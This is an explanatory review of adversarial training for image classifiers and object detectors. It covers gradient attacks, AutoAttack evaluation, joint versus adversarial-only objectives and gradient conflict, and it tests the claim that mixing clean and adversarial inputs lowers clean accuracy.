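# Mutual learning between clean and adversarial objectives, and its effect on clean accuracy

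## Training one network on clean and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make it return a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference. The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates such altered pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Many versions also train on the ordinary pictures, so one network has two objectives, and what it learns for one changes how it handles the other. Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than undefended networks do. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including that training on both objectives at once causes the extra mistakes.

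### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses "clean example" for the unmodified input and "adversarial example" for a version perturbed to fool the model. The direction of the perturbation matters more than its size, so networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

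The size of the change must still be limited, since an attacker could otherwise swap the picture for another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as any valid input z that lies within distance ε of x and that the classifier assigns to a different class. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. For images, distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some work uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which limits the change over the whole picture. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 therefore can't be compared directly with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

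Clean accuracy, also called benign or natural accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Measured robust accuracy tends to be higher than the true value because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

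The loss L grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. In training, the optimiser computes the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce L. An attacker with access to the network uses the same method to increase L, but computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts those instead.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

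x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. The attack moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This takes little compute, but the gradient describes the loss well only near the point where the attacker computed it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

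x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + s · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

The step size is s, and Proj moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-20 takes 20 steps, commonly of size 2/255 when the budget is 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM and PGD as one-step and many-step methods for finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most.

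Whether a defence appears to work can depend on how many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on examples from a one-step attack that pushes each picture towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, the network labelled 73.9% of such examples correctly, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. Under the many-step version of the same attack, it labelled 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network.

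PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein trace this partly to the fixed step size: the loss stops rising after a few iterations, and further steps add little, so a long attack is not necessarily a strong one. The loss function is another cause. A classifier computes a raw score z_i, or logit, for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities p_i. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, the gradient that PGD follows is

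∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i · ∇ₓz_i

When p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0 and both terms are nearly zero. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result can round to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may exist well within the budget.

A defence can produce this effect without making the network any harder to fool. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged and pushes the top probability towards 1. Croce and Hein tested a published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes. The original classifier's gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. They then divided the logits by a constant, which also left every decision unchanged, and the same attack gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

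Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when gradients vanish. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A defence that passes PGD but fails AutoAttack has often disrupted the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

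### The adversarial-only and joint objectives

The method of Madry and colleagues trains on perturbed inputs alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, write its objective as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of pictures, the training program holds the weights fixed, runs PGD for perhaps ten steps, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.

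The network learns to label clean pictures even though this objective has no separate term for them, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations. The worst-case loss on a picture is therefore at least as high as its clean loss, so lowering the worst-case loss also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

Joint training, which some papers call hybrid adversarial training, gives the clean loss a term of its own:

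α · loss(clean) + (1 − α) · loss(adversarial)

Setting α = 1 gives standard training on clean images only, and α = 0 gives training on adversarial images only. At α = 0.5 the two losses have equal weight, but the adversarial loss may still influence training more because it is normally larger and can produce a larger gradient.

Kurakin and colleagues used an early form of joint training. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3 relative to a clean image, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.77. Clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But this was the network whose accuracy collapsed under many-step attacks, so the small drop doesn't show how much clean accuracy would fall with stronger protection.

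### Batch normalisation

The same team found that, to train successfully at this scale with batch normalisation, it was important to put clean and adversarial pictures in the same batch. Batch normalisation is a layer, common in image networks, that works in two steps. For each channel (one of the feature maps inside the network) it computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch and rescales every value v:

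v′ = (v − μ) / √(σ² + c)

The constant c is tiny and prevents division by zero. The layer then applies a scale g and a shift b:

output = g · v′ + b

The normalisation statistics are the mean and variance, computed from the data in the batch. The affine parameters are the scale and shift, which training adjusts like any other weight.

The rescaling step makes the network's output for one picture depend on the other pictures in its batch. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on clean pictures and 1.4 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1.2, so the layer centres neither kind at zero.

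At test time, the normalisation layer uses running averages of μ and σ² from training, so that a prediction does not depend on the other pictures in the batch. After joint training on mixed batches, these averages are computed from both clean and adversarial pictures, so they do not quite fit a clean test picture. After adversarial-only training, they are computed from perturbed pictures alone. Some researchers therefore give each kind of input its own normalisation layers.

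### Two meanings of mutual learning

"Mutual learning" can refer to one network that trains on clean and adversarial inputs together, as in the joint objective, or to two networks that train each other. In the second case, one network might learn from clean inputs and the other from adversarial inputs, while each also learns to match the other's outputs. This is a two-way form of distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs or features.

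When a single network trains on both clean and adversarial inputs, the adversarial loss directly changes the weights that classify clean images. If two networks have separate weights, the adversarial objective affects the clean network only through the outputs that network is trained to match. This difference matters for any explanation of lost clean accuracy.

Across both kinds of training, the objectives can affect each other by four routes:

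- Both losses can send gradients to shared weights, where an update that lowers one loss may raise the other.
- Clean and adversarial inputs can pass through shared normalisation layers, where each kind shifts the statistics that the layer applies to the other.
- A linking loss can penalise the difference between the network's outputs for a picture and for its perturbed version. Training can shrink that difference by improving the adversarial output or by making the clean output worse.
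- A second network can supply targets, and any errors or uncertainty in its outputs then become part of what the first network learns.

A single method may use several of these together, which makes it hard to say which one caused a change in accuracy.

### How far clean accuracy falls

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include adversarial-only training as a baseline in *ExGrad*, which introduces a way of recombining clean and adversarial gradients. They trained a WRN-28-4, a wide residual network with 28 layers and four times the basic width, on CIFAR-10. Over three runs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy averaged 83.0%, while robust accuracy averaged 53.4% under PGD-20 and 49.1% under AutoAttack. They chose the saved version of each network by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which may inflate the robust figures slightly. They report no results for an undefended network.

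*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports that a WRN-28-4 with standard training reached 94.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists nearly the same accuracies for a wider network, WRN-28-10, at 94.78% and 0.0%.

Subtracting 83.0% from 94.92% gives a gap of almost 12 points, but the two teams used different training schedules, and Ding and colleagues held back 5,000 training pictures for validation. Their own adversarial-only network is the fairer comparison. It reached 85.14%, a gap of 9.8 points. They also varied the budget used in training, with the following results for the same architecture:

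| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.92% | 0.00% |
| 4/255 | 90.44% | 33.49% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% |
| 12/255 | 77.86% | 48.22% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% |

The robust accuracy figures may be somewhat high because they come from a large set of PGD attacks rather than AutoAttack. This does not affect the clean accuracy figures. Doubling the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 16 points without improving robustness at 8/255.

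*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the defended models on RobustBench with standard models of the same or a related architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower across 96 defended models. For the 41 with an exact architecture match, the average gap was 7.9 points, with a range from about 2 to almost 16. These averages are a rougher guide than a comparison within one team's experiments, because about a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models at this budget used extra training data and the standard accuracies come from published results rather than new runs under one protocol.

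The network with the 9.8-point gap was trained at α = 0, so its objective had no clean term. Competition between a clean loss and an adversarial loss therefore cannot explain the gap. Experiments that vary α and hold the rest of the training fixed are needed to show whether adding the clean term widens or narrows it.

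## The argument that mutual learning lowers clean accuracy

Yu, Chen and Gan (2023), in *Adversarial Amendment is the Only Force Capable of Transforming an Enemy into a Friend*, blame joint training itself for the extra mistakes on ordinary pictures. Their argument has four steps:

1. Clean and adversarial inputs follow different distributions.
2. Defences train on both kinds at the same "learning ratio".
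3. Learning from both makes the network's decision boundary smoother.
4. The smoother boundary causes new errors on clean inputs.

In this account, an attack pushes pictures of one class across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network switches from one label to another. The defence trains on those pictures with their correct labels, alongside the clean ones. The network then has to fit two sets of examples that lie in different places, and the boundary becomes "fuzzy". The network makes fewer mistakes on adversarial pictures but some new ones on clean pictures near the boundary.

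Yu and colleagues do not formally define "learning ratio". They appear to mean that every example has the same weight in the loss, regardless of how easily an attacker can change its predicted label. Their remedy, AdvAmd, changes those weights and gives adversarial inputs separate normalisation layers.

Their evidence that clean and adversarial examples have different distributions is indirect. They reason that if the distributions were similar, training on both would raise accuracy on both. Clean accuracy falls, so they conclude that the distributions differ. But clean accuracy could fall for other reasons, such as a network too small to fit the extra examples. Training on different distributions doesn't always lower clean accuracy, either. Developers routinely train on flipped and shifted copies of their images, which changes the distribution of the training data and usually raises clean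 accuracy.

### The experiment on object detectors

Most earlier measurements of the loss came from image classification. Yu and colleagues tested whether it also appears in object detection, where a network must draw a box around each object and name it. The usual score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, and a detector scores well if it finds most of the objects with few false boxes.

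The team used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and four widely used detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet and YOLO-V5. They applied three defences to each. One was adversarial training. Another was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. The last was MagNet, which screens and reconstructs each input before the protected network receives it. They made the adversarial pictures with FGSM and PGD, each at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The largest losses came with PGD at ε = 0.1:

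| Detector | Clean AP, undefended | Change under attack, undefended | Clean change, adversarial training | Clean change, distillation | Clean change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | −11.1 | −3.2 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| SSD | 25.8 | −9.8 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 36.4 | −10.9 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −3.4 |
| YOLO-V5 | 48.6 | −14.8 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −5.5 |

Clean AP fell by 0.7 to 5.5 points across all 48 combinations of detector, defence and attack setting. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the reported variation between random seeds in a later comparison on clean COCO pictures was at most 0.07 points. The defences did help against the attack, reducing YOLO-V5's loss under PGD at ε = 0.1 from 14.8 points to between 7.6 and 7.9.

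Clean accuracy fell more at ε = 0.1 than at 0.01, and more with PGD than with FGSM. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their diagnosis, because a stronger attack moves the adversarial pictures further from the clean ones. But the networks that Ding and colleagues trained only on adversarial pictures also lost more clean accuracy as the perturbation budget in training rose. So the trend would appear even if mixing clean and adversarial inputs did no harm.

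The three defences also lower clean accuracy by almost the same amount, differing by no more than 0.4 points for any one detector and attack setting. The methods work very differently, so this close agreement could come from a shared cause, but it could also come from a shared training procedure.

### The variance proof

Yu and colleagues offer what they call a theoretical proof that joint training smooths the boundary. They treat the undefended network's "judgment distributions" on clean and adversarial inputs as two normal random variables, X and Y, with variances σ_X² and σ_Y². They then use the standard rule for a weighted sum, Z = aX + bY. If X and Y are independent,

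Var(Z) = a²σ_X² + b²σ_Y²

The argument is that the combined distribution has a larger variance than either of its parts, and that this larger variance makes the decision boundary smoother. The rule used for the variance of a weighted sum is correct, but it does not support the claim that the variance is larger. If two independent parts each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1/2, the variance of their sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, which is half that of either part.

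The example is typical, because whenever the weights are positive and add up to 1, the variance of the weighted sum cannot exceed the larger of the two original variances. According to a footnote in the paper, correlation between the variables would not change the conclusion. Clean and adversarial inputs probably are correlated, since the attacker makes the adversarial input from the clean one, but even perfect correlation raises the variance in the example only to 1. The paper's conclusion holds for a plain sum of independent variables, with a = b = 1, because the variances then add. But a plain sum is a poor model of joint training, because training never adds the network's output for one picture to its output for another.

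A mixed training set is better described as a mixture, in which each example comes from either the clean distribution or the adversarial one. With equal shares, its variance is

(σ_X² + σ_Y²)/2 + (μ_X − μ_Y)²/4

where μ_X and μ_Y are the means. For variances of 1 and means of 0 and 1, this gives 1.25, which is larger than either part, as Yu and colleagues claim. But if the means are equal and the variances are 1 and 4, the mixture has a variance of 2.5, well below 4. For the mixture to exceed both parts, the squared distance between the means has to be more than twice the difference between the variances. Whether that holds for real images is a question for measurement, and the paper reports no estimate of the means or variances.

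Even the mixture formula does not describe the trained network, because X and Y stand for the undefended network's judgments, and training on adversarial images changes the weights that produce them.

### Variance and the decision boundary

The proof also assumes that a larger variance means a smoother boundary and that a smoother boundary means more clean errors. A one-dimensional example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose each input is a single number x, and that two equally common classes, A and B, follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and the same variance σ². The best boundary is x = 0, and the probability that an input belongs to class B is

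P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²))

At x = 0.5, this probability is 73% if the variance is 1 and 56% if it is 4. With the larger variance, the probability changes more gradually around the boundary, which is one sense of "smoother", but the boundary stays at 0. A classifier that learned from the wider distributions would give every input the same label as before, with less confidence, so its clean accuracy would not change.

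Training changes clean accuracy only if it moves the boundary. With the variance still at 1, suppose that an attack shifts half of class A's training examples one unit towards class B, while class B stays where it is. The best boundary for this training set is at about 0.2, and accuracy on clean inputs falls from 84.1% to 83.6%. So a mixed training set can lower clean accuracy, as Yu and colleagues suspect. Accuracy falls in this example because the attack shifts only one class. If it had moved half of each class one unit towards the other, the variance within each class would have risen from 1 to 1.25, but the boundary would have stayed at 0.

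### Defensive distillation as first published

Two of the three defences in the experiment did not originally involve joint training. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced defensive distillation, which trains two networks on the same clean pictures without generating any adversarial examples. The first network learns from ordinary labels. It divides its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, and a high temperature makes those probabilities more even. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. At test time, T returns to 1.

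Papernot and colleagues also described the result as a smoother model, whose outputs change less when the input changes slightly. They expected this smoothness to help the model generalise, whereas Yu and colleagues cite it as a cause of lost clean accuracy. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean inputs at temperature T = 20 rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. No temperature they tried lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.37 points on either dataset.

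The smoothness was largely an effect of scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a network trained at a high temperature compensates with much larger logits. At T = 100, the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. When T is set back to 1, the network becomes extremely confident and its gradients almost vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein later tested. After Carlini and Wagner corrected for the scale, their attack produced the target label on 96.4% of the digits they tried, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they described three further attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

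For their experiment, Yu and colleagues cite a later version of the method, from *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). In that paper, Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that attackers could evade the original and changed the labels that the second network learns from. They added an "outlier" class and gave it more probability on pictures where the first network was uncertain. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, against 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. This method doesn't require the defender to generate adversarial examples either, so the loss of 1.1 points cannot come from mixing them with clean ones.

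### MagNet as first published

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) leaves the classifier it protects unchanged and places autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild a picture, in front of it. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders only on normal pictures, assuming they would rebuild unusual inputs badly. A detector rejects an input if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, or if the classifier's output changes too much between the two. A "reformer" passes the remaining inputs through an autoencoder, which should remove small perturbations, and sends the result to the classifier.

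With Meng and Chen's detectors and reformer, clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST. Most of the CIFAR-10 loss comes from the design. Meng and Chen set one detector to reject up to 0.5% of normal validation images and two others to reject up to 1% each, and the reformer slightly distorts clean images. In a separate test with eight reformers and no detectors, clean accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3%. The classifier's weights and decision boundary stayed the same throughout.

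Later attacks defeated MagNet. Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker who knew its parameters could defeat it, and proposed choosing the autoencoder at random so that the attacker would not know which one was in use. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports a success rate above 99% for an attacker who trains a separate copy of the defence and makes adversarial examples against that copy. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker unaware of MagNet could bypass it with examples made against the undefended classifier.

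These designs make the results of Yu and colleagues hard to interpret. A defence that never trains on adversarial pictures produces the same network whatever attack comes later, so it should have one clean score per detector. Yet for Faster R-CNN, the drop in clean accuracy ranges from 1.7 to 3.5 points with MagNet and from 1.4 to 3.3 with distillation, depending on the attack. Yu and colleagues must have adapted both methods in some way that depends on the attack. They describe MagNet as training on relabelled adversarial samples together with clean ones, which does not match its original design. They do not describe the adapted versions or explain how they extended distillation to a detector's boxes, which are coordinates and have no class probabilities to copy.

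If all three defences trained on the same adversarial pictures, their nearly equal losses are easy to understand. The experiment would then be comparing three variants of joint training and offer no independent evidence from other kinds of defence.

### How strong the attack was

The damage to the undefended detectors is also surprisingly small. PGD at ε = 0.1 lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 37.0 to 25.9. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget equals 25.5/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Other teams have reduced the AP of undefended detectors almost to zero with smaller budgets.

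In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked Faster R-CNN with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, a smaller detection dataset than COCO. AP fell from 80.4 to between 0.0 and 0.2, depending on which part of the loss the attack raised. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) reports a fall from 39.8 to 2.8 for SSD on COCO, also with 20 steps at 8/255. On PASCAL VOC, its undefended SSD fell from about 72 to about 4 even at a budget of 2/255.

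| Study | Detector and dataset | Budget | Undefended AP, clean | Undefended AP, attacked | Clean AP after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.1, pixel scale not stated | 37.0 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 80.4 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 58.5 |
| *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* | SSD, COCO | 8/255 | 39.8 | 2.8 | 27.8 |

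The AP values are not directly comparable across rows, because a box in the lower two rows counts as correct at 50% overlap, while the standard COCO score also averages over stricter thresholds. This difference cannot explain why one undefended detector kept 70% of its score and the others kept 7% or less.

Yu and colleagues name the software library they used for the attacks but give neither the number of PGD steps nor the pixel scale. If their pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of one level, which would make the limited damage less puzzling. They say their attacks mainly target an object's category rather than its position, but this is unlikely to explain the limited damage either, since Li and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN to 0.1 AP by attacking only the category loss.

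Another possibility is that the adversarial pictures came from a different model. In the published algorithm for AdvAmd, the attack runs against the original, undefended network before the new training begins. The paper does not specify whether the other defences used the same pictures, or whether the adversarial test set was remade for each defended detector. If the test set was not remade, the defended detectors' scores measure only how well they resist an attack aimed at another network, which can be far easier. Meng and Chen found that a reformer's accuracy was at or near 0% on examples made against that same reformer, but above 90% on examples made against a different one. Reusing the test set would therefore inflate the measured robustness of the defended detectors, but it would not explain why the undefended ones did so well, unless the pictures came from some other model.

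A defence that resists only weak attacks may lose little clean accuracy. AARD, an earlier defence for detectors, kept SSD's clean AP at 75.4, compared with 76.2 without a defence, and had a reported AP of 41.5 under attack. When Li and colleagues retested it with the same attack budget, reducing only the step size, AP fell to 0.7, so AARD had kept its clean accuracy without providing any real protection.

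In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, adversarial training reduced Faster R-CNN's clean AP by about 9%. The corresponding losses were 27% and 30% in the two studies with stronger attacks, so the 9% figure may understate how much clean AP a detector loses when it is made truly robust.

### Controls that would test the hypothesis

*Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, also found that adversarial training made SSD more robust but less accurate on clean pictures, on both PASCAL VOC and COCO. The cause of this loss in accuracy is much less certain than the loss itself. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, SSD lost 12 points of clean AP on COCO even though it trained only on perturbed pictures, not on a mixture of clean and perturbed ones.

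Yu and colleagues could reply that a network trained only on adversarial pictures loses clean accuracy solely because it is trained on one distribution and tested on another. That reply supports the first step of their argument but undermines the others, because the mismatch would then lower clean accuracy without any mutual learning. An experiment that varied only the share of clean pictures in training could distinguish the two explanations. If learning from both kinds lowers clean accuracy, a network trained only on adversarial pictures should be more accurate on clean ones than a network trained on both. If the mismatch lowers it, adding clean pictures should raise it.

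Simpler checks could address the other gaps. Researchers could measure how far the network's internal features shift between clean and adversarial images, and whether the decision boundary moves as the share of adversarial images grows. They could also run distillation and MagNet in their original forms, without adversarial training data. If clean accuracy still fell, something other than mutual learning would have to explain it.

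## Weighted losses and conflicting gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared joint and adversarial-only training on the same network five years before Yu and colleagues published their argument. Their adversarial-only networks had lost clean accuracy. To test whether this was only because those networks never saw a clean image, they repeated the training with half of each batch clean and half adversarial.

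### Joint and adversarial-only training on the same network

On CIFAR-10, the undefended network reached 92.20% clean accuracy. The defended networks gave these results, with robust accuracy measured at the budget used in training:

| Budget | Clean accuracy, joint | Clean accuracy, adversarial-only | Robust accuracy, joint | Robust accuracy, adversarial-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
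| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 92.04% | 91.77% | 83.94% | 84.70% |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.95% | 88.38% | 67.29% | 68.69% |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 81.74% | 75.75% | 34.45% | 39.76% |

Joint training kept more clean accuracy in every row. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarial-only network lost 12.6 points and the joint one lost 7.5. The same team ran six settings on MNIST. Joint training did better in five of them, and the difference in the sixth was 0.06 points.

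This is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues' explanation predicts. Part of their claim still holds, because adding adversarial pictures to clean ones made the joint network less accurate on clean pictures than the undefended one. But adding clean pictures to adversarial ones raises clean accuracy.

In 11 of the 12 settings the joint network was less robust, and at 8/255 it gained 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues halved the training budget from 8/255, they recovered about as much clean accuracy but lost 13 points of robust accuracy. Mixing in clean images therefore seems to lose less robust accuracy for a similar gain, although the two teams used different networks and attacks. The robust accuracy reported for the joint networks may also be too high, since Tsipras and colleagues attacked with PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack.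 On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that only the network trained without clean images stopped losing accuracy as the attack took more steps.

Two other papers contain similar comparisons. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet, a common image network. With equal weights on the two losses, ResNet-18 reached 76.27%, against 74.56% for adversarial-only training. For ResNet-34, equal weights gave slightly lower accuracy than adversarial-only training (77.68% against 77.91%). *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) describes a method that saves time by making adversarial versions of only a small, representative subset of the training images. Adding the remaining images as clean inputs raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, but this comparison is less strict because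 the amount of training data also changed.

### Early experiments with the mixing ratio

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues reported that this raised test accuracy, and that another team, which replaced whole batches with adversarial images, saw no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues themselves saw a small loss on ImageNet. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from memorising its training set. Such a constraint helps when labelled images are scarce, but it can do more harm than good on ImageNet, where large networks still make many mistakes on the training set.

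They also varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. The second column below is calculated from their loss formula, assuming they kept their usual weight of 0.3 for each adversarial image.

| Adversarial pictures in the batch | Their share of the total loss weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
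| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial pictures per batch more than doubled accuracy under attack, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. The difference between 78.2% and 78.3% is well within sampling error for a test on 50,000 pictures. Using more than 16 gave almost no further protection. Kurakin and colleagues report that it lowered clean accuracy by up to 1 more point, though their figures show 1.3. As in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the network trained without clean pictures had the lowest clean accuracy.

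All of these networks trained on one-step attacks, so the losses in clean accuracy in the table apply only to weak protection. The loss also depended on the type of one-step attack. In a separate comparison, training against FGSM reduced clean accuracy from 76.8% to 74.9%, while training against the attack that aims for the least likely label reduced it only to 76.3%. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a single step computed from the correct label leaves a pattern in the image that reveals the label, an effect they call label leaking. Part of that network's loss in clean accuracy came from learning this pattern, which helps only on FGSM images.

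Developers normally fix the weight α before training, so trying another balance means training another network. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by making the weight an input to the network. During training, the method draws a random weight for each picture, uses it in the loss, and passes it to small side networks that rescale and shift the features after each normalisation layer. The user can then choose the balance at test time. An early version did worse than networks trained for one fixed weight, which Wang and colleagues traced to shared normalisation statistics. They report that after they separated those statistics, the single network matched or beat the dedicated ones. If so, most of a network's parameters can serve both objectives without much harm to either.

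### When two gradients conflict

Even so, the two losses may call for different changes to the same weight. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, and g_a the gradient of the adversarial loss. If the optimiser takes a small step of size η against some direction g, the losses change by about

change in clean loss = −η · (g_c · g)

change in adversarial loss = −η · (g_a · g)

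The gradients conflict if their inner product g_c · g_a is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other.

Take a network with just two weights, where g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−2, 1). The inner product is −2 and the angle is about 153 degrees. One way to remove the conflict is to subtract from g_a the part that points against g_c:

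g_a′ = g_a − (g_a · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) · g_c = (−2, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The same operation on the clean gradient gives g_c′ = (0.2, 0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the possible updates compare as follows:

| Update direction | Value | Change in clean loss | Change in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial gradient alone | (−2, 1) | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Average of the two gradients | (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.05 | −0.15 |
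| Projected adversarial gradient, g_a′ | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Average of g_a′ and g_c′ | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The average raises the clean loss here because the adversarial gradient is more than twice as long as the clean one. If the two had the same length, their average could not raise either loss, whatever the angle between them. So whether joint training is harmful depends on the relative size of the gradients as well as on whether they conflict.

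The first two rows are also consistent with the matched comparison on CIFAR-10. Following the adversarial gradient alone raises the clean loss four times as much as following the average. When the gradients conflict, the adversarial term raises the clean loss, and the clean term offsets part of that increase.

### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

Xue and colleagues argue that gradient conflict is the main reason why a weighted average of the two losses gives a poor balance between clean and robust accuracy. They measure it as

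μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. In the two-weight example, μ is about 4.2. It is a looser measure than the sign of the inner product, because μ is positive whenever the directions differ at all. Two gradients of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have μ = 0.5, yet a small step along either one lowers both losses.

Their theorem links μ to the perturbation budget. For a small perturbation δ, the adversarial gradient is approximately g_c + Hδ, where the matrix H describes how the clean gradient changes as the pixels change. Some algebra then gives

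μ ≤ ½ · ‖g_a − g_c‖² ≈ ½ · ‖Hδ‖²

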